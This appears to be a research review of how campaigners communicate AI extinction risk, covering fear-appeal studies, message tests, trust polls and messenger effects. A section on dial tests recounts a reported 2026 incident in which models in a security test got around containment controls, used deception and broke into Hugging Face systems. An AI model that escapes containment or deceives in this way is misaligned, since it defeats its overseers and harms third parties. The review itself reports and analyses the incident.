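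Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford who published under a first name, tested full articles. A computer assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, each explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasized promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

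The frightening article raised people's view of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2 per cent rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 9 per cent of those who read the frightening article. If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error on that seven-point gap is about four points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low.

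The study used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone, such as a vivid example, could explain the differences between them. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes some false positives likely. The comparison with the control group is the strongest part of the study. It supports the evidence from the before-and-after tests that a single article can raise people's perception of the risk, at least while they are filling in the survey.

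### How people respond to frightening messages

People who believe in a danger do not always act on it. Psychologists have studied this gap for decades through fear appeals, which are messages that try to change the audience's behaviour by describing a threat to them. Most of this research is about health. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) summarises the best-known account, the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992.

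According to the model, someone reading a leaflet about tetanus first weighs how bad the disease is and whether they could get it. A reader who thinks the danger is trivial or remote puts the leaflet down, while one who feels threatened goes on to consider whether anything can be done. That judgment depends on two beliefs. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works, here that the vaccine prevents tetanus. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out, by getting to a clinic and paying for the injection.

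Readers who feel threatened and believe they can protect themselves deal with the danger and get vaccinated. If they feel threatened but helpless, they try to manage their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists common ways to do this, including avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the threat. A more frightening leaflet could make things worse for these readers.

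Extinction from AI looks like a hard case for such a message. The threat is extreme, but people have no simple protection like a vaccine, and a citizen may reasonably doubt that a letter to a representative would restrain a trillion-dollar company. If the model is right, many people will probably dismiss the idea as science fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly claim that people disengage from messages about extinction because they avoid thinking about death.

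The evidence on fear appeals in general is more encouraging. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Compared with a milder message or none, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This means a typical person who saw a fear appeal ended up further in that direction than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. If fear appeals had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

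Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action would help or that the audience could carry it out. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even when such a statement was missing. In the studies that compared the two directly, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.34 to 0.24).

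*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) found, across 158 comparisons, that fear appeals had more effect when they included a statement that the recommended action works. Telling people that they were able to do it made no detectable difference. This evidence suggests that campaigners, who often stress how easy it is to sign a petition or email a politician, would do better to show that petitions and emails have changed something. But only one of the studies that Bigsby and Albarracín found had varied the two kinds of statement separately, so the finding about people's ability to act is tentative.

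Other psychologists read the literature less favourably. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Six studies qualified, and in those the effect of a threat depended on efficacy, as Witte's model predicts. The two larger reviews are also not fully independent, since Albarracín worked on both and they share many studies.

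Much of the disagreement arises because researchers seldom observe behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 54 articles, which generally report better attitudes and stronger intentions after a fear appeal. Only one measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

### Did hope or a proposed action help?

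The AI studies show little sign of the denial that Witte's model predicts. Far fewer people insisted that the risk was extremely low after reading Johanna's frightening article than in the control group, which is the opposite of what widespread rejection of the message should produce. Readers found that article less credible than the others, which may be a mild form of rejection, but it still raised their view of the risk.

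Denial could also show up later or in other ways, since people paid to finish a survey can't easily avoid the subject. Someone may also accept that the risk is high and then stop thinking about it. This may be true of some voters who think extinction is likely but don't rank AI among their main issues.

The effect of hope depended on what Johanna asked people to support. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work, which partly explained their support. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding about response efficacy.

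Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest among people who read the frightening article, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to favour a pause. This makes sense, because someone who has just read that researchers are making good progress on safety has less reason to stop the work. A campaign for a regulator can therefore use an optimistic tone, but the same tone may reduce support for a pause.

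Hope and efficacy are also easy to confuse. "Scientists are working on this" is hopeful, but it gives the reader nothing to do and may suggest that other people are handling the problem. "This law would stop companies releasing dangerous systems, and it needs three more votes" offers an action that works, and the message can still be as alarming as the writer wants. Johanna's hopeful article described efforts to reduce the risk, so it tested something between hope and efficacy.

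None of these AI studies had the design needed to test the theory properly, which would require four randomly assigned groups. Two would read a mild account of the danger and two a severe one, and one group in each pair would also read evidence that a particular law would reduce the danger. Under Witte's model, the severe account should work best with the evidence and could do harm without it.

Findings from health research also may not apply to AI. About 80 per cent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's review concerned health, and roughly half the samples were aged 18 to 22. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it whatever anyone else does, but a person who writes to a politician about AI gains nothing unless many others do the same. More encouragingly for campaigners, Tannenbaum and colleagues report that fear appeals work better for actions people take once than for habits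 they must keep up, and voting or writing a letter is closer to a one-time action.

### How long the effects last

Georgiadis's summary cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but the Existential Risk Observatory did not check whether the effects lasted in its own participants. Recent experiments on other topics suggest that much less than half may persist.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people a median of ten months after a human or an AI had tried to change their views in a text conversation. Human persuaders had initially moved attitudes by 7.3 points, but only 0.4 points remained at follow-up, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 6.8-point rise in Georgiadis's study shrank in the same proportions, between a third of a point and one point would remain.

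*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a test in which people discussed social media with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. Three weeks later, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation remained.

Conversations differ from articles, and a warning about extinction may be more memorable than an argument about social media. It may also lead people to find out more. Johanna's participants were slightly more likely to say they would look for information or talk about AI risk after reading either the frightening or the hopeful article. Doing so could renew the article's effect, but nobody checked whether they did. YouGov's figures show no rise in concern about extinction between April 2023 and June 2025, and so give no sign that the effects of warnings built up.

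A follow-up would be easy to run. Hoes and Gilardi excluded people who had taken part in one of their experiments from the later ones, so they could evidently tell who had already answered. Researchers could use the same records to invite those people back a month later and ask them again.

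## Should campaigns lead with extinction or with harms people already see?

When Americans compare short messages about AI side by side, they find warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings about extinction. This doesn't settle which warnings a campaign should lead with, because researchers have not yet measured which ones prompt more people to act, and campaigners disagree about what they want people to demand.

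### The case for talking about extinction plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) explains why it speaks bluntly about extinction. Lawmakers usually compromise, so a bill meant to keep humanity alive would normally lose its strongest parts on the way through a parliament. MIRI's staff think lawmakers will keep those parts only if they understand that the technology would otherwise kill everyone, including their own children. They also believe that audiences notice when someone is managing them, and that plenty of other organisations already offer a watered-down message. They accept that they will lose some invitations by being blunt.

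Soares argues in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that campaigning on a substitute topic also tends to produce laws about that topic instead. A rule against deepfakes, for example, would not stop a company from building superintelligence. Campaigners who privately think deepfakes are a minor problem will also sound slightly odd when they argue about them, and listeners may conclude that they are confused or hiding something. Soares doubts that there is time to spend many years moving the public's attention from familiar problems to extinction. He recalls dinners where people worried about AI cautiously brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he feared a superintelligence that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years.

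ControlAI, a campaign group that seeks an international ban on superintelligence, talks about extinction and no other AI risk. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour acknowledge that a ban would require governments to give up economic and military advantages and put pressure on countries that refused to join. Ministers would be tempted to settle for less, and a public that only vaguely disliked AI would probably let them. The paper also describes how easily discussion shifts from extinction to other concerns. A US senator asked Sam Altman whether he had been thinking of jobs when he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman did not correct the senator and talked about employment.

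ControlAI's staff have met lawmakers more than 300 times, and 120 lawmakers publicly support its campaign. In Canada, one employee with no previous experience in policy briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. These figures show that politicians will listen to an argument about extinction, but it's unclear whether they would have responded less to an argument about jobs, because nobody briefed a comparable group about jobs instead.

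*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the group's recruitment of lawmakers with that of eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote. It rates further funding for ControlAI as probably among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction risk seriously. But the campaigns differed in cause, staff and starting advantages, so the comparison is better evidence of ControlAI's skill than of the strength of its message.

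### The case for starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and a campaign agency, also want to prevent extinction. They think voters will demand strong laws sooner if campaigners begin with what those voters already care about.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 57 per cent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69 per cent worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with AI. The foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* concludes that people expect AI to make almost everything they care about worse. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan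 allt* (2026) reports the same pattern in Sweden, where people were even more pessimistic.

A law that voters demand because of one harm may also reduce another. For example, news reports have linked chatbots to the suicides of several teenagers. A legislature might respond by making companies test their models before release, give independent auditors access to them, and pay for the damage the models cause. The same auditors could later check whether a model helps people build weapons or resists being shut down. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental politics, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause.

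They concede that it might not happen. Lawmakers could pass age limits for chatbots and consider the matter closed, or the industry could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. Voters who fear for their jobs might be content with money for retraining.

How much this matters depends on which law one thinks is necessary. People who believe companies can build superintelligence safely if others check their work would see compulsory tests and audits as real progress. MIRI's staff believe nobody currently knows how to build it safely, so they would see the same law as leaving the main danger in place. The argument over messages is therefore partly a disagreement about policy, which testing messages can't resolve.

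Soares's point about honesty applies only to campaigners who don't care about jobs or children. Someone can truthfully say that they worry about job losses and worry more about extinction.

Seismic also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. Respondents used 15 sliders to place themselves between pairs of opposing statements. A statistical procedure combined sliders whose answers tended to move together, and another sorted similar respondents into 20 groups. The researchers then picked out five groups that were more worried about AI, or had jobs more exposed to it, and were also more inclined to take civic action. They recommend two in particular:

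- "Tech-Positive Urbanites" mostly have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
- "World Guardians", about 31 million people, tend to be older, richer and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry more about future generations than about their own work. Sixty per cent of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

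A few of the 20 groups were bound to look readier to act than the rest, and the survey recorded only what people said about their own habits. Seismic could check the result by repeating the survey with new people to see whether the same groups appear.

### The case against promoting extinction talk

Some critics don't want campaigners to raise extinction at all. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this passage and disputes it.

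Critics of leading with extinction point to people AI has already harmed. A woman whose face appears in fake pornography, or a man rejected by a biased hiring program, can show what happened to them. Regulators have limited staff and newspapers have limited space, so attention to a hypothetical disaster takes attention from real victims, who often have little power to win it back. Talk of an all-powerful machine may also help AI companies, because it advertises their products and distracts lawmakers from what the companies are doing now. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide social and environmental damage that researchers have already documented.

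The objection is stronger for people who doubt that extinction is likely. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), the best-known recent warnings depend on a chain of three claims: AI will rapidly improve itself, it will become superintelligent, and its goals will then prove lethal. Anyone who rejects one of these claims will think that the warnings draw attention away from people AI already harms for no good reason.

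Critics also cite RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a survey in which only 3 per cent of AI researchers said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. But no single worry dominated, and the leading answers included malicious use (11 per cent) and jobs (7 per cent). Researchers who worry most about malicious use may also take extinction seriously, and malicious use can itself be catastrophic.

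*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms. One step is that the warnings increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that rapid development then led to the warnings. Even if the warnings did bring in money, that would not show that they caused governments to neglect present harms. The paper does accept that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from those harms.

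### How the messages scored

The main evidence for leading with jobs and children is the MaxDiff test that Trippenbach and colleagues published in November 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes, and 1,063 Americans compared the messages in random sets of four on 20 and 21 October.

| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
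| Children | High, with the most consistent scores | Women; people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as least compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least compelling | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

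The paper's abstract puts existential risk last "across all demographics", which overstates the result. The youngest adults ranked two themes below it, and some other groups ranked it second to last.

With 1,063 people, 15 questions and four messages per question, each message appeared about 3,500 times. Suppose that people picked one message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 700 times. Its score would be

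(1,200 − 700) / 3,500 ≈ 0.14

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so if all messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero, and some will be negative even if all 18 are persuasive. A message with the two counts reversed would score −0.14 but would still have been the favourite 700 times, compared with 875 if people had picked at random. The extinction messages may therefore have persuaded people even though they came last.

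Trippenbach and colleagues don't give their formula. They explain that an average of zero means people picked messages as best and worst almost equally often, which fits the simple count above. It could also fit a method many researchers use instead, a statistical model that estimates how likely people are to choose each message, because those estimates often centre on zero too. With messages displayed at random, both methods should rank them in much the same order.

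Chance is a small problem in a test of this size. For the message that scored 0.14, the margin of error would be between about 0.02 and 0.04, depending on how consistently each person chose. The wording of the messages is a bigger problem, because each theme had only three. One mental health message, in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average from zero to below zero. The three sentences about extinction are also a small sample of the ways to talk about it.

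Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, a subject much closer to what critics of extinction talk want to discuss. So the results also don't show that people turn away from every kind of catastrophe.

The paper's focus groups cast doubt on whether jobs, the winning theme, would lead to political action. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs could therefore win every comparison and still lead people to retrain rather than contact their representative.

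### Why people might avoid the subject of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI.

#### Thoughts of death

The claim that people avoid thinking about death rests on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people hold more strongly to their culture's values. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a delay, they all rate essays that praise or criticise their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly than the others do.

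Other laboratories have often failed to reproduce this result. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories tested a classic version of the experiment on 2,220 people and did not find the effect under any conditions. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis of the data under many assumptions, most of which produced evidence against the effect. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports further failures, as does *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, which covers two experiments, one with 101 Norwegians and one with 784 Americans.

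The published literature looks more favourable, partly because journals are more likely to publish successful experiments. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) combined 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but estimates corrected for selective publication ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

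*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviews at least 643 studies. By its estimate, the true effect of a reminder of death in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.05 and 1.77, so the reminder could make people much more defensive or much less so. Replication Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) points out this range but questions whether the large negative effects are real, since no published study has reported one, and suggests that the statistical model may be wrong.

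The theory's claim that reminders of death make people think about death has held up. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, collected data from 3,447 people in 22 laboratories. Those who wrote about death were afterwards more likely to produce words related to it, for instance by completing "COFF" as "coffin". It is much less certain that people then become defensive.

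Some of the paper's own examples also fit this explanation poorly. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose after news coverage of a teenager's suicide. The most engaging story was about a death, although not the reader's own. Trippenbach and colleagues also count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in changing opinion. They explain that people in 1983 remembered the Second World War and could picture a ruined city. That may be right, but if so, the prospect of mass death did not itself put viewers off.

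#### Exponential growth

People tend to greatly underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year. Experiments have found this bias even in highly educated people, so it is better supported than the effect of death reminders. This bias could lead someone to think superintelligence must be a long way off.

But about two-thirds of Americans already say AI is advancing too quickly, so they don't seem to need an accurate forecast to want a slower pace. The same bias should weaken warnings about future job losses, yet people found those warnings the most compelling. The bias may make extinction seem less urgent, but it can't easily explain how the themes ranked.

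#### Personal reference

Research on personal reference is mainly about memory. It finds that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this to politics and argue that people engage more with a danger that affects their own lives.

Other evidence suggests that a danger need not be personal to concern people. Clearer Thinking found that Americans were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. In the MaxDiff test, even people without children ranked messages about children second. Seismic recommends the World Guardians as one of the two best audiences, although they feel that their own jobs are fairly safe. People may respond to messages about jobs and children because these harms are familiar and easy to picture, whether or not they expect to suffer them.

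A survey experiment could distinguish between the explanations by changing one feature of an extinction message at a time. Existential risk includes permanent disempowerment, so one group could read that AI might kill everyone, and another that it might take power permanently but leave people alive. If the obstacle is that people avoid thinking about death, the second message should work better. Other groups could read a version that explains doubling, or one about their own town.

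### Does extinction talk reduce concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their three experiments to test the critics' claim that attention to extinction crowds out attention to present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that stories about extinction, present harms and benefits would differ in content but not in tone. The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the critics are right, the same headlines should also have lowered people's ratings of present harms.

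| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First, 3,000 people | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same (1 to 5) | Third, 4,800 people | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | Second, 3,000 people | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
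| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi corrected their p-values for the number of tests they ran.

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the critics predict, although only one of those six is significant. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance. When the larger third experiment measured the same rating, it rose slightly, and the reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3. A drop of more than about 0.2 is therefore unlikely, at least among the Americans who took part.

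In the third experiment, every group also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi argues that public debate therefore needn't be "either-or". A campaign that mentions both kinds of harm is unlikely to undermine itself, and the dial tests in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) favour a script that moves from current problems to future ones.

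The experiments answer only part of the critics' objection. They are good evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction make ordinary people forget about bias, but nobody has tested in the same way whether those warnings lead governments to neglect it. People can worry about two things at once, whereas a parliamentary committee has time for only a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

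Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. Signing a petition is closer to mobilisation than answering a rating scale, but the main article includes no results for it.

### Counting what people do

A field test could compare the messages by what people do after reading them. A campaign group could write to randomly chosen voters, asking them to contact their representative about the same bill, such as one requiring independent safety tests. The group would randomly assign each voter a letter that argued from harm to jobs and children, from extinction, or from both. It would then count how many people used the link in each version to send a message.

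Such a test has to be large, because few people respond to a letter from strangers. If 1.0 per cent acted after one version and 1.3 per cent after another, the group would need about 20,000 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Three versions would take about 60,000 letters, which a national campaign could afford.

To decide between the two camps, the group would need to do more than count messages, since MIRI and ControlAI expect softer arguments to attract people who will settle for too little. It could read the messages and record whether people asked for retraining, safety tests or a ban. Some months later, it could ask the same people to support a stricter bill. If those who had read about jobs dropped out much more often, that would support the warning about half-measures. If they stayed, starting with familiar harms would look like a good way to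 recruit people for the larger cause.

Campaigners could run a similar test on lawmakers without asking anyone to say things they don't believe. Staff could give every office the same facts about jobs and extinction, randomize which came first, and then count the speeches, parliamentary questions and votes that followed. Even a test of several hundred offices would detect only large differences, but it would be better evidence than a list of supporters with no comparison group.

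The critics' claim about governments would be harder to test. Researchers could count the hearings, grants and enforcement cases on present harms, and compare countries where leaders took up the extinction warning in 2023 with those where they did not. If the critics are right, work on present harms should have grown more slowly where leaders talked about extinction. But countries differ in many other ways, and a government that worries about one danger from AI may be more willing to regulate all of them.

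## Which messengers and events make the danger believable?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In one set of focus groups, warnings from company heads did not make catastrophic risk plausible to conservatives, but an account of a real incident later did. Researchers have not yet tested whether the same warning about catastrophe works better from one person than another, so advice about messengers relies mainly on polls about trust.

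### The Engagious dial tests

Engagious, a focus-group firm, held dial tests on 28 and 29 July 2026 and again on 13 and 20 August. In each round, conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to a script in favour of AI safety rules.

The firm's staff expected that they would have to earn credibility by talking about problems people already had with AI before they could bring up catastrophe. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build the technology, as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberal participants found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

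In August, Engagious replaced the three men with a simple account of a recent incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), during a security test in July, the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most participants had not heard about this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both conservatives and liberals, who no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

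The firm now recommends a script in four steps:

1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. **Emerging problems:** the Hugging Face incident, including the models' use of deception.
3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening people by itself.
4. **Government action:** the Department of Energy tests AI systems, companies report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch", the United States tightens export controls on AI chips, states may pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and citizens get more say over data centres.

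Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently. Some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

Participants also heard a script that argued for optimism about AI, and did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. Engagious itself calls the arguments in that script weak, so the safety script has not yet been tested against strong opposing arguments.

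The tests give campaigners a promising idea but only weak evidence that it works. Engagious reports no group sizes or dial scores, and no comparison group heard a neutral text. The script also changed in other ways between the rounds. July's claim that AI was making people dumber did poorly because users did not believe it of themselves, while August's claim that AI was dehumanising did much better. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes, or a different mix of participants, could have made the August groups more receptive.

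The order of the four steps is even less certain than the value of the incident, because Engagious reports no script with a different order. A survey experiment could test both by randomly assigning people to hear either the company heads' warnings or the incident, and to hear about current problems either first or last.

In July, participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for incident reports or independent tests may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could kill millions, but a campaign to halt development probably would, because a halt would require people to give up much more.

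### What the incident shows

Believing that the Hugging Face break-in happened doesn't require trusting anyone's judgement about the future, so even a listener who thinks Altman exaggerates can accept it. OpenAI admitted what its models had done, although this was embarrassing. Hugging Face published its own report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour.

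The incident is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim, that AI systems can get around controls and do harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" for this reason. But OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and was testing their hacking skills, so an opponent could reply that the company should have expected trouble. Campaigners can answer that OpenAI had also built barriers to contain the models, and those barriers failed. They would find it harder to defend a direct jump from the break-in to human extinction, which requires many further steps.

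People can also accept the incident but disagree about what to do. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the incident proved no single company could solve AI safety in secret. He wanted "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". OpenAI argued that models with strong hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. A campaigner who tells the story without proposing a response may persuade people that they need more AI.

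OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, but most of the August participants had not heard of it. A dramatic event can apparently get weeks of coverage in the technology press without reaching ordinary voters, so campaigners who want to use one have to tell people about it themselves.

### Whom people trust

Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Another 3 per cent trusted them a lot.

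More Americans trust independent scientists to make decisions about AI than trust the general public or government. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a May poll in which 54 per cent trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make these decisions, compared with 47 per cent for the general public, 41 per cent for state governments and 36 per cent for Congress.

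Describing a scientist as "independent" may matter a good deal. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. People viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought the scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. Someone introduced as "a leading AI scientist" may therefore sound like part of the problem. A campaign could instead introduce Geoffrey Hinton as a scientist who left Google so he could speak freely.

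Scientists also have an advantage on AI that they lack on climate change, in that Walter and colleagues found political ideology much less closely related to people's views of AI scientists than to their views of climate scientists. The advantage is limited, because Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

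In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, respondents trusted university researchers and international bodies most for guidance on AI safety, but one in five trusted nobody. That share rose to 29 per cent among conservatives and 30 per cent among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. Many worried people therefore also distrust experts, and a documented incident may persuade them more than an endorsement.

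Departing employees have seen the work firsthand and often give up a good salary to speak, which should make them more believable than an executive who stays. The resignations of September 2026 drew wide attention. But former colleagues can dispute their account, and secrecy agreements may stop them from giving details. These polls don't show how much the public trusts departing employees.

Religious leaders have no product to sell and can reach people who rarely listen to scientists. They can speak with authority about whether it is right to risk human lives, but they have to rely on others to estimate the risk. A bishop and a computer scientist could appear together, each speaking about what they know.

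Politicians have the opposite problem from scientists, because they may persuade their supporters but put off their opponents. Joint statements by politicians from both parties would reduce this risk. In the May poll, 34 per cent of respondents chose their member of Congress as the better judge of AI regulation, 26 per cent chose the head of an AI company and 40 per cent were unsure. Daily AI users preferred the company head by 44 per cent to 34, so a messenger who puts off most voters may still be useful with enthusiasts.

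### Does the messenger change the effect?

Polls about trust don't directly measure who is persuasive. People who distrust a car dealer may still believe him when he says a car has faulty brakes, because admitting it could lose him the sale. Similarly, someone who wouldn't trust Sam Altman to write the rules for AI might still take his warning about its dangers seriously.

To test which messengers make the danger believable, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same warning about an AI catastrophe and change only the name attached to it. No one appears to have published results from such an experiment. The closest studies cover other topics or change more than the name.

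In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a message about AI's effect on the environment. The message was positive or negative and came from a scientist or a journalist. People then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. Compared with no message, the negative message lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive message raised them by about 20 points in both cases. The messenger detectably affected only one of the many other outcomes, the appeal of a fridge with AI.

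This suggests that content matters more than messenger, but the differences tested were small. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers had much the same reason to believe both versions. A scientist and the head of an AI company differ much more, as do the topics of electricity use and extinction.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for policy arguments, which persuaded readers equally whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human. People reading a short text in a survey may pay little attention to who wrote it. They would probably pay more attention to the source on television, where they can see the speaker's face and an opponent can attack the speaker's motives.

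Two other experiments come closer to the question:

- In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read one of four texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Each author came with a different text, so a difference in reactions could be due to either.
- Zhang (2026), in *Data for* *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment on 635 Chinese adults. Each saw a social media post about a risk from AI, attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Zhang has published the data without an analysis. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between any two sources.

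*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) also varied the message and its source, but its messages were about racial bias, automation and chatbots.

Campaigners could run the missing test cheaply by showing each group the same statement with a different signatory. To avoid inventing quotations, they would need a statement that several people sincerely endorse, such as the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, which both scientists and company heads signed.

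### Are company warnings marketing?

People often explain executives' warnings as advertising for their companies' products. Executives may also hope that frightened governments will pass rules that favour their companies, such as a requirement for licences that only a large company can afford.

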